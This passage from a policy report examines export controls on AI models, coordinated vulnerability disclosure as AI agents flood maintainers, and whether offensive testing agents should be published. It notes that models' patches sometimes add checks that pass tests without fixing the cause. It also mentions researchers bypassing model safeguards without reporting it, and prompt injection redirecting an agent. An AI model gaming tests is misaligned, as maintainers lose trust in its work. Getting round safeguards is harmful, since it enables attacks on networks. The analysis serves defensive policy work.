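The United States had a rule for AI models on its books throughout the dispute, but it would not have achieved what Lutnick wanted. Entry 4E091 covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS would normally have refused a licence to export these weights, and the rule extended to some models made abroad.

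Commerce abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Harvard Law Review treats the entry as gone from that point, but the law firm Pillsbury describes companies having to judge the risk themselves while the rule formally remained.

Commerce could in theory have invoked 4E091 against Anthropic in June 2026 if Fable 5 had exceeded the training threshold. Relying on the rule would have been awkward, because Commerce officials had instructions not to enforce it. It would also have done little to restrict foreign users, because it controlled model weights, which users do not receive when they prompt a model.

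The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control a foreign person's use, over a network, of an item under US export jurisdiction if the Commerce Secretary decides that this use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS would still have to specify by regulation which items, users and countries need a licence. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22.

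The bill's sponsors were mainly thinking of Chinese companies that rent American chips in foreign data centres. The Senate version mentions remote access for training AI models that can carry out offensive cyber operations. That wording would better fit a foreign company that rents chips to train its own attack model than one that logs in to use Gannet. The House text is broad enough to cover both.

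The bill was in the Senate Banking Committee in March and, according to Mayer Brown, was still pending at the end of June. There is no sign of a vote since. The bill's existence counts against Commerce's reading of current law. One of its Senate sponsors, Dave McCormick, said that BIS has no authority to require a licence when someone uses controlled chips remotely to train a model. This evidence is useful but not decisive, because Congress sometimes passes a law to settle a doubt rather than to fill a gap.

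If the bill became law, it would apparently not cover a scaffold that Harrow had published, even when foreigners used a copy on Harrow's server, because published software is not under export jurisdiction. It could still cover the closed model behind the scaffold.

BIS also has a quicker option, Mayer Brown suggests: it could define the technical features that concern it and place models with those features in 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the control list. Developers would at least know the threshold before their models crossed it.

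### China's draft catalogue

China took a different approach on 16 October 2026, when its commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. It would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

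The draft would also reportedly prohibit the export of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for discovering vulnerabilities. These two items bear most directly on testing agents, since an agent like Gannet does both jobs, often within minutes of each other. Their effect would depend heavily on the final wording and thresholds. A rule that defined malicious code to include every exploit could stop a Chinese company from selling such an agent abroad at all, while one based on the product's purpose would lead to the same arguments as the term "specially designed" does in the United States.

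The draft reportedly leaves out the kind of access that Commerce tried to control in June. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not letting foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. A Chinese firm might therefore need permission under this catalogue to install its testing agent at a German bank, but not to run the same agent for that bank from a server in Shanghai. BIS took a similar position before Lutnick's letter.

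The commerce ministry describes the revision as a routine update not aimed at any country. A researcher quoted by Global Times presents it as a way to stop dangerous technology from spreading. The article also stresses keeping core Chinese technology at home. That aim better explains the exception for online access, because a customer who uses an agent through a website cannot easily take it apart but can still use it against someone else's network.

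The ministries were still taking comments in October, and no final list seems to have followed. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, published that month, reports that until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

### Why published weights escape

| Measure | Foreigners using a hosted model | Private transfer of weights abroad | Weights already public |
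|---|---|---|---|
| Entry 4E091 (2025, now rescinded) | Not covered | Licence for the most heavily trained closed models | Exempt |
| Lutnick's letter (June 2026, withdrawn) | Licence for every foreign person | Licence | Did not arise, as both models were closed |
| Remote Access Security Act (House version, not law) | BIS could require a licence | Left to existing export rules | Apparently outside |
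| China's draft (October 2026) | Reportedly not covered | Prohibited or restricted, if listed | Excluded |

The military-intelligence provision that Lutnick used applies only to items under the American export regulations. Those regulations exclude published material, so the provision does not cover it either. China's draft excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or other means.

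Both exclusions have a practical reason. A licence requires someone to ask permission before handing an item over, but anyone with a copy of the weights can hand over another. Just Security points out that controls on open models would force developers to check each user's identity, which would destroy the models' openness and still do little about domestic misuse.

AsiaOne reports that the Chinese draft would simplify licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a laboratory might still need some kind of licence before first publishing a restricted model. This could matter well beyond China because Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3. A similar American rule would face free-speech objections.

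An operator who loses access to a closed model can switch to an open-weight one. If Gannet had depended on Fable 5, its operator could have changed the configuration on the evening of 12 June and carried on with a weaker model. Cutting off access to a closed model may therefore set a determined attacker back only by the months that open-weight models lag behind closed ones. But a defender whose contract or security policy allows only one supplier may have to stop work.

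If controls can still help at some chokepoints, as Khawam argues, the plausible ones all come before a model's weights are published. Officials could control private transfers of weights, as 4E091 briefly did on paper. They could also try to stop developers from distilling closed models into open ones. The case for treating access as an export is strongest for distillation, although a rule against bulk copying would prevent it better than a ban on foreigners.

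The other candidate for control is computing power, where the United States has acted most recently. Under the BIS chip rule of November 2026, overseas data centres that already provide large amounts of computing to companies based in places including China have 90 days to get a licence to continue. The rule also requires licences for most exports of the chips it covers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. BIS names cyber-espionage and cyber-disruption among the uses it wants to prevent.

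That rule could slow the training of the next powerful open-weight model. It will do much less to limit the use of models people have already downloaded, because running a testing agent takes only a tiny fraction of the computing power that training a model does.

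## Does coordinated disclosure work when agents find the flaws?

Coordinated disclosure deals with the flaws an agent finds, so it works the same way whether the agent's model is closed or free to download. An operator can report an agent's discovery just as she would report her own, and maintainers have already fixed hundreds of flaws that AI models found. But agents find flaws much faster than maintainers can assess and repair them, and several agents may find the same flaw while its first finder is keeping it secret.

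### From the finder to the public

Suppose Gannet, while testing the parcel company, gets into a server through an unknown flaw in a commercial label-printing program. The consultant running Gannet becomes the finder, and the company that makes the program is the vendor. Disclosure then usually goes as follows:

1. The consultant checks that the flaw is real and gets the parcel company's consent to report it, since her contract probably makes the test confidential.
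2. She reports it privately to the vendor, ideally with a reproducer, a short program or set of steps that triggers the flaw.
3. If the vendor doesn't answer, or many vendors use the same faulty code, she asks a coordinator such as CERT/CC for help.
4. Everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret for a set period, the embargo, while the vendor assesses the report and writes a fix.
5. The vendor releases the fix, normally with an advisory and a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue.
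6. The consultant publishes the technical details. If the vendor misses the deadline, she may publish them without a fix.

The vendor can run the reproducer whether a person or an agent wrote it. US export rules shouldn't hinder vulnerability disclosure, because they exclude technology shared for that purpose.

Researchers and vendors long disagreed about whether there should be an embargo. As Happe and colleagues recount, supporters of full disclosure published flaws to force defenders to act, while vendors and emergency response teams preferred private reports. A vendor could ignore a private report for years, but publication revealed the flaw to attackers before anyone had a fix. A deadline is the compromise, because the finder keeps the flaw private at first but the vendor knows it will eventually be made public.

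### Deadlines and legal duties

The international standard on disclosure, ISO/IEC 29147, advises vendors on receiving reports and publishing advisories but does not set a deadline for disclosure. CERT/CC's long-standing default is to publish 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix exists. The best-known deadline, 90 days, comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software.

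Project Zero changed its disclosure rules on 13 November 2026. Since 2021 it had given vendors up to 90 days to release a fix, plus 30 days for customers to install it. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that the team will now publish on a fixed deadline, whether or not a fix is available, and will shorten that deadline in 2027 and 2028. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) introduced shorter deadlines for the flaws its models find.

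| Finder and period | Deadline | Full details after an early fix |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 days | 30 days after the fix |
| Project Zero, now | 90 days | Day 90 |
| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | 60 days | Day 60 |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | 30 days | Day 30 |
| Anthropic, reports made before 1 January 2027 | 90 days | 45 days after the fix |
| Anthropic, reports made from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for high or critical severity, 45 for the rest | 30 days after the fix |

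Both organisations allow only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives the example of a vendor that releases a fix on day 47. In the first stage, the details now come out on day 90 instead of day 77 under the old rule, so this vendor gains 13 days. A vendor that needs all 90 days to release a fix loses the 30 days that the old rule allowed before publication. Project Zero has granted exceptions only five times in 12 years.

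China and the European Union also require vendors to report some flaws to the authorities. Under Chinese rules from 2021, a vendor must tell the industry ministry about a flaw within two days of learning of it, often long before a fix exists. The same rules forbid anyone to share an unpublished flaw with a foreign organisation or person other than the vendor. A Chinese operator whose agent found a flaw in German software could therefore tell the German vendor, but not CERT/CC, the American coordination centre.

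The EU's Cyber Resilience Act instead requires reports when a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. From 11 September 2026, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning this and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. These reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, not to the public.

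The EU duty depends on reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission. Gannet exploited the flaw at the parcel company, but its break-in was authorised, so it would not trigger the duty. If a criminal's agent used the same flaw a day later, the 24-hour period would start when the manufacturer found out.

### What AI developers have promised

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies to open-source software and to closed software that the company has permission to examine. A human researcher generally confirms each finding before Anthropic sends it. Anthropic labels the report as the work of AI and includes a candidate patch if it has one. It tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many findings. It usually accepts the maintainer's view of how severe a flaw is. If a maintainer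 hasn't replied after 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days.

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws in open-source and commercial software, including those found through "AI- or agent-powered" analysis. When OpenAI announced the policy in June 2025, in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), it left disclosure timelines open-ended by default. This spares overworked volunteers a fixed deadline, but it also gives slow vendors less reason to hurry.

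Each policy covers only flaws the company itself discovers. A consultant who runs Gannet with Claude as its model decides what to do with the results, as does anyone running an open-weight model at home.

Disclosure of a flaw led the designers of HAWK, a method for signing digital documents, to withdraw it the day after publication, according to PostQuantum.com. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

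Nobody had deployed HAWK, which made the case easier because there were no customers to protect and no patch to distribute. A similar weakness in a signature method that banks already used would have taken far longer than a day to deal with.

### More reports than maintainers can handle

The open-source program curl moves data over the internet and has billions of installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has documented how AI changed its disclosure process. According to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, the project was getting three or four reports a week in September 2025, and a security team of seven quickly dismissed most of them. By late October 2026 it was getting about ten a day, Stenberg wrote in his weekly letter.

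Many of the early AI reports were made up. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one that invented the faulty function, the crash and the debugging session. The curl project had paid for valid reports since April 2019. It stopped paying on 31 January 2026 to reduce what *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026) calls "terror reporting". It also moved security reports from HackerOne, a platform for receiving them privately, to GitHub, where it develops its code. Stenberg soon called that move a mistake, and curl returned to HackerOne in March but did not resume payments.

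Then the reports became accurate and took more work to assess. The team can quickly dismiss an invented crash, but a correct, well-written report may take hours or days, and most still don't describe a security problem. Stenberg (2026) explains in *ignore the slop* that the project can't simply discard these reports because its users would remain exposed to the real flaws among them.

On 14 October 2026, curl published 24 vulnerabilities in a single release, after a six-week cycle instead of the usual eight. Ten days later, the team had confirmed another 13. The project therefore began taking reports of low or medium severity in public on 26 October, as Stenberg (2026) had announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. Over 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity, so curl no longer embargoes most of the reports it receives.

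Stenberg hopes outsiders will help assess the reports and check the fixes before each release. He accepts that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit the minor flaws. This compromise seems reasonable for a flaw that needs a combination of settings nobody uses, but it would be much riskier for one that attackers could combine with other minor flaws to mount a serious attack.

The project also asked for more reports by joining OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free service for open-source maintainers who want regular scans, in October. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the first result was one email announcing 45 vulnerabilities, plus 23 ordinary bugs. Anthropic's analysis rated one vulnerability medium and 44 low. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck examined curl's decisions on the 34 reports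 published by early November. The curl team had judged that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and left nine undecided. The 19 were about three-quarters of the reports the team had assessed, though some may have described real bugs.

Mozilla's paid engineers made the 423 Firefox fixes of April 2026, but a small open-source project may have nobody free to read reports of the same quality.

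#### Anthropic's ledger

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic itself also reports flaws in open-source code and keeps a public ledger of them. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed in the ledger as it stood on 2 November, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

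Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) lists 629 patches for 5,087 flaws reported in 680 projects. That is a better ratio than VulnCheck's, but still only about one patch for every eight reports. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that VulnCheck used only the 217 entries with the ledger status "fixed", and notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. He also points out that neither count includes fixes that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make quietly in their own products.

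Some maintainers had also had little time to respond, because the ledger grew from 2,736 entries to 7,349 between 8 September and 2 November. But the number marked fixed rose by only 15 in those eight weeks, even though the first 2,736 entries were already in the ledger when the period began.

Anthropic also has a backlog of flaws to review. By November its models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376. The company has also fallen behind its own timetable for publishing flaws. In November it had still not published some serious flaws that it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

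### How a queue defeats a deadline

Suppose a project receives 40 valid reports a week, fixes 10 and takes them in order of arrival. It can't catch up by working steadily.

By the end of week *t* the project has received 40*t* reports, and it needs 4*t* weeks to fix them all, so the last report from week *t* is fixed 4*t* − *t* = 3*t* weeks after it arrives. That delay is 12 weeks (84 days) for week four, which just meets a 90-day deadline, and 15 weeks (105 days) for week five. Some reports from the fifth week miss the deadline, and all reports from the sixth week onwards do.

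With a deadline of 45 or 60 days, the first reports to miss it are from the third week, or from the second week if the deadline is 30 days. Extending a 90-day deadline by 14 days would help little, because the last report from week five would still be a day late. If the project doubled its repairs to 20 a week, it would meet the 90-day deadline until the thirteenth week. At the original repair rate, 1,560 reports would be waiting after a year.

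Once every report waits longer than 90 days, engineers who fix flaws in the order they were reported are always working on ones the finders have already published, while newer flaws approach publication untouched. It would be better to fix the most serious flaws first. If nine in ten reports were below high severity, as at curl, only about four a week would be urgent, and the project could fix those at once. It would have time for only six of the other 36, so most of those would never be fixed.

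But someone has to read all 40 reports to find the four. According to Stenberg's slides, assessment is the slow part, and a confirmed flaw is usually quick to fix.

### When several operators find the same flaw

An embargo protects users only from people who have not found the flaw themselves. Suppose ten operators are searching the same program, and each has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw in any month. The chance that none of them finds it is about 90% (0.99<sup>10</sup>) over one month and 74% over three. With 100 operators, those chances fall to 37% and 5%.

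These numbers are illustrative and assume that the searches are independent. Many operators use the same few models, so once one agent has found a flaw, the others are more likely to find it than they would be if their searches were independent. Anthropic reports that rediscovery is increasing, but gives no rate. Stenberg has received duplicate reports from people running the same tools, and he expects somebody else would have reported the 45 findings if Anthropic hadn't.

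VulnCheck sees a similar trend in Anthropic's ledger, where duplicates rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. It attributes the rise to the backlog, because the longer a flaw sits there, the more time others have to find it. That is plausible, but the sudden jump may also reflect a clean-up of the records, and a duplicate could be a flaw that Anthropic's own models found twice.

Rediscovery is most dangerous when the second finder is an attacker. VulnCheck has found evidence of real attacks using only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. This is weak evidence that embargoes are keeping flaws from attackers, because attacks can go unnoticed and the figure excludes flaws that nobody has catalogued yet. It does suggest that attackers are not yet using every flaw AI can find, and that publishing them all immediately would give attackers new flaws to exploit.

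A fix can also reveal the flaw, because an attacker can compare the old and new code. Silvanovich argues that language models have made this so fast that defenders should assume an exploit exists as soon as the patch does. On that view, withholding the details after a fix mostly creates a false sense of secrecy, but Anthropic still plans to wait 30 days before publishing them.

Anthropic's delay in publishing details probably has some value for now. In the attack that Unit 42 recovered, the agent downloaded a public exploit instead of working one out from a patch, and published details help that kind of attacker. The delay is less useful against a skilled group, and will become less useful against everyone as cheap models improve.

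### Proposed remedies

#### Triage by AI

Models might also be able to sort the many vulnerability reports they generate. An agent can run a reproducer, check which versions have the flaw and look for earlier reports of the same bug. Judging how serious a bug is is harder. According to an analysis that Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5% of a set of findings high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

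Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the Anthropic findings they reviewed, but that figure is not directly comparable with curl's many rejections. The firms reviewed only a sixth of all findings, and they counted a finding as valid if the bug was real, even if the maintainer already knew about it or would not fix it. The number of useful reports matters more to a maintainer than the number of true ones. The curl reports came from OSS Scanner, which sends findings that no human has reviewed.

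#### Reports with patches

Anthropic includes patches where possible, as it did in many of its reports to curl, but a patch helps only if it is correct. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws under varied conditions. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing the program's behaviour. Both models had low success rates, often closing some routes but missing others, or adding checks that passed the tests without removing the cause.

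Six difficult flaws are not representative of everyday bugs, and newer models may do better. Still, the result gives maintainers reason to check each patch carefully, which takes up some of the time the patch was supposed to save. If assessment is the main bottleneck, as at curl, even a perfect patch speeds up only the easier part of the job.

#### Pooled reporting

If ten operators find the same flaw, the maintainer would prefer to receive one report, not ten. Finders could send their results to a shared coordinator that merges duplicates before contacting the maintainer. Anthropic has removed one obstacle by letting Glasswing partners share findings with other companies, regulators and maintainers (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*).

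A pool would need people to run it, and its list of unfixed flaws would be valuable to any spy or criminal who broke in. Anthropic's ledger avoids that risk by publishing only a hash of each new finding, a fingerprint that reveals nothing about the flaw but lets anyone check the details against it later. Hashes can prove when Anthropic recorded a finding, but two descriptions of the same flaw have different hashes, so someone still has to see the contents to spot duplicates. Chinese researchers also could not lawfully contribute unpublished flaws to a foreign pool.

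#### Changed deadlines

Shorter deadlines give a second finder less time to use a secret flaw, and they push vendors to speed up. The vendors Project Zero consulted objected that publication could expose users while vendors were still improving their processes. They also said that engineers might fix a flaw with a deadline before a worse one that has none, and that a vendor that could not meet the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero is reducing its deadline in stages because of these concerns.

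The organisations also disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect how long it is kept secret. Project Zero ignores severity, reasoning that a minor flaw is just as easy for an attacker to find. Anthropic gives minor flaws more time than serious ones, while curl gives them no embargo. Anthropic's approach makes sense if the aim is to get the worst flaws fixed first, and curl's if secrecy has become too much work. Neither suits flaws in power plant equipment, which may take months to update. Anthropic says it will agree on a separate timetable in such cases.

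A deadline does little to help a volunteer project that lacks the staff to meet it. Anthropic exempts unreviewed findings, such as those from OSS Scanner, from its new timelines, so scans of curl in 2027 will not start a 30- or 45-day countdown. Some projects may soon have nobody to receive a report. Stenberg noted in October that the current maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library that curl can use, will stop work on it in April 2027. He doubts that a new team will appear in time.

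## Should an agent be published, held back or reviewed first?

A researcher who finds a flaw can tell the vendor and wait for a patch before publishing the details. Harrow cannot do this before it releases Gannet, because it did not build the agent around any one flaw. Delaying the release does not help by itself, because the models Gannet can call keep improving.

Tool-makers have to weigh how much a release would help defenders against how much it would help attackers. They mostly do this alone, since neither the United States nor the European Union requires approval before they post a testing agent's code. But academic conferences have begun to ask about misuse, and several bills in Congress would give officials a say over the models that agents depend on.

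### The case for publishing

Security researchers have argued about releasing attack tools since the 1990s. Happe and colleagues trace the case for open release to the full-disclosure tradition, whose supporters think defenders need to know what attackers can use. Defenders can also run a published agent on their own networks without asking a supplier.

Scientists need the code too, because agents' results vary so much between runs that a reported success rate means little unless other people can repeat the experiment. Clients can read the code to check how it enforces a list of permitted addresses before they let an agent onto their network.

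Happe and colleagues cite two studies on a similar question, whether it is ethical to teach attack techniques. Both conclude that defenders must learn these techniques to become competent, and recommend safeguards such as supervision, codes of conduct and certification. Harrow can't supervise people who download Gannet the way a university can supervise its students.

Some companies make the broader argument that holding back open-weight models would damage the wider AI industry. In July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering restrictions on these models, Nvidia organised an open letter defending them on these grounds (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*). According to Masnick, OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the outcome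 because it sells the chips that people use to run these models, and Anthropic has one because it sells access to closed models.

### The case for holding back

Happe and colleagues derive a test from the medical principle of doing no harm. If a tool lowers the barrier to attack significantly more than it helps defence, its maker should not release it publicly. They acknowledge that this contradicts the hacker community's tradition of full disclosure.

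A mistaken release is also permanent. Khawam points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and the same is true of source code. If Harrow instead keeps Gannet private for six months and then decides that it was too cautious, it can still publish.

Publishing the source code also shows attackers which lines to delete. A packaged product hides those lines, but Happe and colleagues note that language models can now turn finished programs back into readable source code, which weakens this protection.

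How much Harrow would achieve by withholding Gannet depends on which part it withholds. Cochise has only 630 lines, and a competent programmer who has read a description of it could probably write something similar in days. Withholding a scaffold like that would barely slow an attacker, and it would prevent other researchers from checking the results. The case for withholding is much stronger for a module that disguises payloads from antivirus products, or for weights tuned on unpublished exploits, because attackers would find these harder to reproduce and a small charity that wants to test its website can do without them.

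Nobody seems to have measured how much any published testing agent has helped attackers or defenders, so tool-makers who apply the test are relying on judgement.

### What 54 papers reported

Researchers who build offensive agents often acknowledge that others could misuse them, but they seldom report doing anything specific about it. Happe and Cito, in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, audited 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that each presented an agent able to carry out attacks. In June 2026 they found 35 through Scopus, an index of academic publications, and 19 more by following citations to two early papers, one of them their own. They left out benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice, and programs that write exploits without carrying out a test.

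They scored each paper on eleven points, which they drew from the 2012 Menlo Report, a US statement of ethical principles for computing research, and from recent conference rules:

- whether the paper discusses ethics, ideally in its own section
- who is affected and how they benefit
- how the benefits compare with the harms
- whether the authors recognise dual-use risk
- how future models might change the agent's impact
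- how the authors protected the experiment and its immediate target
- whether an ethics board reviewed the work, where that was relevant
- whether the authors reported new vulnerabilities to vendors
- whether they reported guardrail bypasses, meaning ways round a model's safeguards, to its developer
- on what terms they released the agent
- what they advise defenders to do

Happe coded the papers, and two language models then coded them separately as a check. Both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

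| What the paper reports | Share of the 54 papers |
|---|---|
| At least one measure to protect the experiment | 91% |
| Dual-use risk | 57% |
| Both good and bad consequences | 44% |
| Public release of the source code | 39% |
| Any advice for defenders | 31% |
| Any effect of future models | 17% |
| A concrete mitigation of misuse | 15% |
| Code withheld or restricted for security reasons | 7% |

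Eight papers included a concrete mitigation. This meant disclosing a vulnerability or bypass, restricting access to the agent for security reasons, or recommending defences specific to AI attackers, such as tarpits that waste an agent's time. If general advice on securing a network also counts, about a third of the papers qualify.

The size of the gap depends on the definitions. Happe and Cito also tried a very generous count, in which they treated silence about the code as a decision to withhold it and any protection of the lab as awareness of misuse. By that count, 52 papers recognised the risk and 38 mitigated it. But protecting the lab doesn't help people outside it if someone attacks their networks with the finished agent, so the stricter count seems closer to what the public would care about.

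Only two papers warned that better models would make their agents easier to abuse. This is a serious omission in the others, because an operator can swap in a stronger model long after an agent is published.

Among researchers who released their code or prompts, 70% recognised dual-use risk, compared with 44% of those who released neither. Those who released them were also more likely to offer defenders some advice. This suggests that researchers who publish are not more careless than those who don't.

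#### Bypasses that nobody reported

Nine of the 54 papers describe getting round a language model's safeguards, and none mentions telling the model's developer. In three more papers, the researchers chose a model partly because it had weaker safeguards. Happe and Cito suspect that researchers now see bypasses as a normal by-product of building an agent. Three teams did contact model developers, but to report dangerous abilities they had observed rather than a bypass.

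Coordinated disclosure would have suited these bypasses well because a bypass of a closed model, unlike the release of a general agent, has an obvious vendor who can often act on a report. Anthropic, for example, trained a new filter after Amazon researchers reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Happe and Cito want researchers to report bypasses to developers routinely and give them time to respond before publishing. Disclosure would help less with open-weight models, because a developer cannot update the copies people have already downloaded.

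#### What an audit of papers cannot show

Happe and Cito measured only what authors wrote, and a team might have emailed a model developer or kept its code private for security reasons without saying so. Happe and Cito therefore describe a missing item as a gap in reporting, not as misconduct.

The audit also does not show whether anyone used the 21 published agents in an attack, or whether the withheld ones would have caused harm. It leaves out commercial products and tools released without a paper. Most of the papers predate the conferences' 2026 rules, so the audit provides a baseline for judging those rules but no evidence yet of their effect.

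### What conferences now require

Six leading security conferences can now reject a paper if its authors have not dealt with ethics properly. According to Happe and Cito, the conferences' requirements for 2026 differ widely.

USENIX Security requires the most from authors, who must include an ethics section, identify the people their work affects, weigh the harms and explain why they went ahead. They must also describe their mitigations or list the harms they have left unmitigated. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy also requires an ethics section from everyone, but makes most of the other items conditional. ACM CCS asks for an ethics discussion only where relevant, and then refers authors to USENIX's rules. NDSS expects authors to anticipate possible harm from publishing their research as well as from conducting it. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS give authors only a sentence or two of guidance.

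None of the six requires every author to discuss misuse. Several require authors to disclose any vulnerability they find, but that rule would rarely affect testing agents. Only one of the 54 papers reported a new vulnerability, and the other agents mostly automated known attacks. An ethics board may not get involved if the agent attacks only an isolated network and the study has no human participants.

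Most of the audited papers would have failed the new rules, since only 37% had a separate ethics section. Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will do much to close the gap between recognising a risk and reducing it, because future authors can meet the requirement by adding one. They propose asking authors about the terms of release and advice to defenders. They would also involve an ethics board whenever an agent can reach the public internet, because the agent might accidentally attack an outsider.

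Those changes would make the rules more useful, but a conference can apply its rules only to papers submitted to it. A team can post its code months before a reviewer sees the paper and leave the code online if the paper is rejected. Harrow may never submit a paper.

### Between publishing everything and nothing

Tool-makers can also publish some parts of an agent and keep others private. *Unbundling AI Openness* (2025) calls this "differential openness" and offers policymakers a taxonomy of it. Makers of a testing agent have at least five options, which protect against different things.

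#### Withholding parts

Harrow could publish Gannet's planner and its test logs but withhold the module that disguises payloads. Other researchers could then study how the agent plans and repeat many of its results, while an attacker would still have to build the missing module. This works only if the missing part is hard to replace. Six papers in Happe and Cito's audit withheld their full code but printed the offensive prompts, which could give readers much of what they need to rebuild a small agent.

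#### Delay

A 90-day delay helps when a vendor uses it to write a patch. Delaying a general agent helps only if Harrow gets others to use the time, for example by teaching makers of security products to recognise Gannet's behaviour. A developer of a powerful model can make better use of a delay by letting selected defenders search important software for flaws before wider release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. That advantage lasts only until open-weight models catch up, which takes months.

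#### Sharing on request

Sharing code on request lets researchers repeat an experiment and lets the tool-maker know who has the code. Four of the audited papers restricted access in this way or explicitly withheld the code for security reasons. Sharing on request depends on checking who the recipients are and on all of them keeping the code private. It can also exclude capable people who have no university or company behind them. Under this arrangement, Harrow would lose the export-law exclusion for published code.

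#### Built-in limits

Happe and colleagues recommend fail-safe defaults, a long-standing principle in security engineering. For example, Gannet might copy data out of a network only if a person authorises it. Such limits protect clients from an operator's mistakes. They can also protect outsiders if a prompt injection redirects an honest operator's agent, but an attacker who has the source code can remove the limits.

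#### Releasing without the strongest model

Harrow could publish the scaffold with a weak model as its default and keep its own tuned weights private. The default would limit only users who have no better model or do not know how to connect one. Keeping the weights private protects more, because nobody can get them by changing a configuration file.

A sensible combination for Gannet would be to publish the basic scaffold with its limits switched on, share the attack-specific parts only on request, and report any bypass to the model's developer beforehand. This would not stop a determined criminal, who could use a general-purpose agent such as Hermes instead.

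### Could a review board decide, as in biology?

Biologists have more experience with research that could be dangerous to publish. In 2011, two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board first recommended leaving key details out of the papers, then supported publishing revised versions, and both appeared in 2012. The Dutch government treated publication as an export and required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get a licence before he sent his paper to an American journal.

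The United States adopted a policy on "dual-use research of concern" in 2012. It applied to federally funded work with 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins if the work might have one of seven effects, such as making a disease easier to spread. Later rules required research institutions to review such work and agree with their funders on a plan to reduce the risk. Officials expanded the policy in 2024, and in May 2025 a presidential order called for it to be revised or replaced.

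Happe and colleagues suggest that a board could assess how a new offensive AI model might spread and be misused before its makers publish it, using levels of precaution similar to those for biology laboratories. If a research model can sabotage critical infrastructure by itself, for example, they say researchers should test it only in isolation and should not publish it openly.

The comparison has limits, because somebody who reads a paper on an altered virus still needs a laboratory, materials and training to make it, whereas an attacker who downloads an agent can run it the same day. Happe and colleagues emphasise this difference in cost. It arguably strengthens the case for reviewing agents, since publishing a working agent is closer to sending out the virus itself than to publishing a paper about it.

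But the same low cost makes a review harder to enforce. Biologists usually depend on institutions and grants, and a government can make that support conditional on a review. Gannet's developers need only a few computers and an account with a model developer. If a board turned them down, they could publish anyway, and so could somebody in another country.

A board would also struggle to say what needs review. The 2012 policy had a list of pathogens, but no comparable list exists of dangerous scaffolds, and ordinary coding assistants can do some of the same work. An approval would not stay valid for long, because a board that approves Gannet with this year's model can't know what Gannet will do with next year's.

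A review board seems most useful for universities that plan to publish specialised attack models. Such projects should be few enough for experts to examine, and the university can enforce the board's decision. Reviewing every new scaffold would take far more work for less benefit.

### European law and the Pall Mall Process

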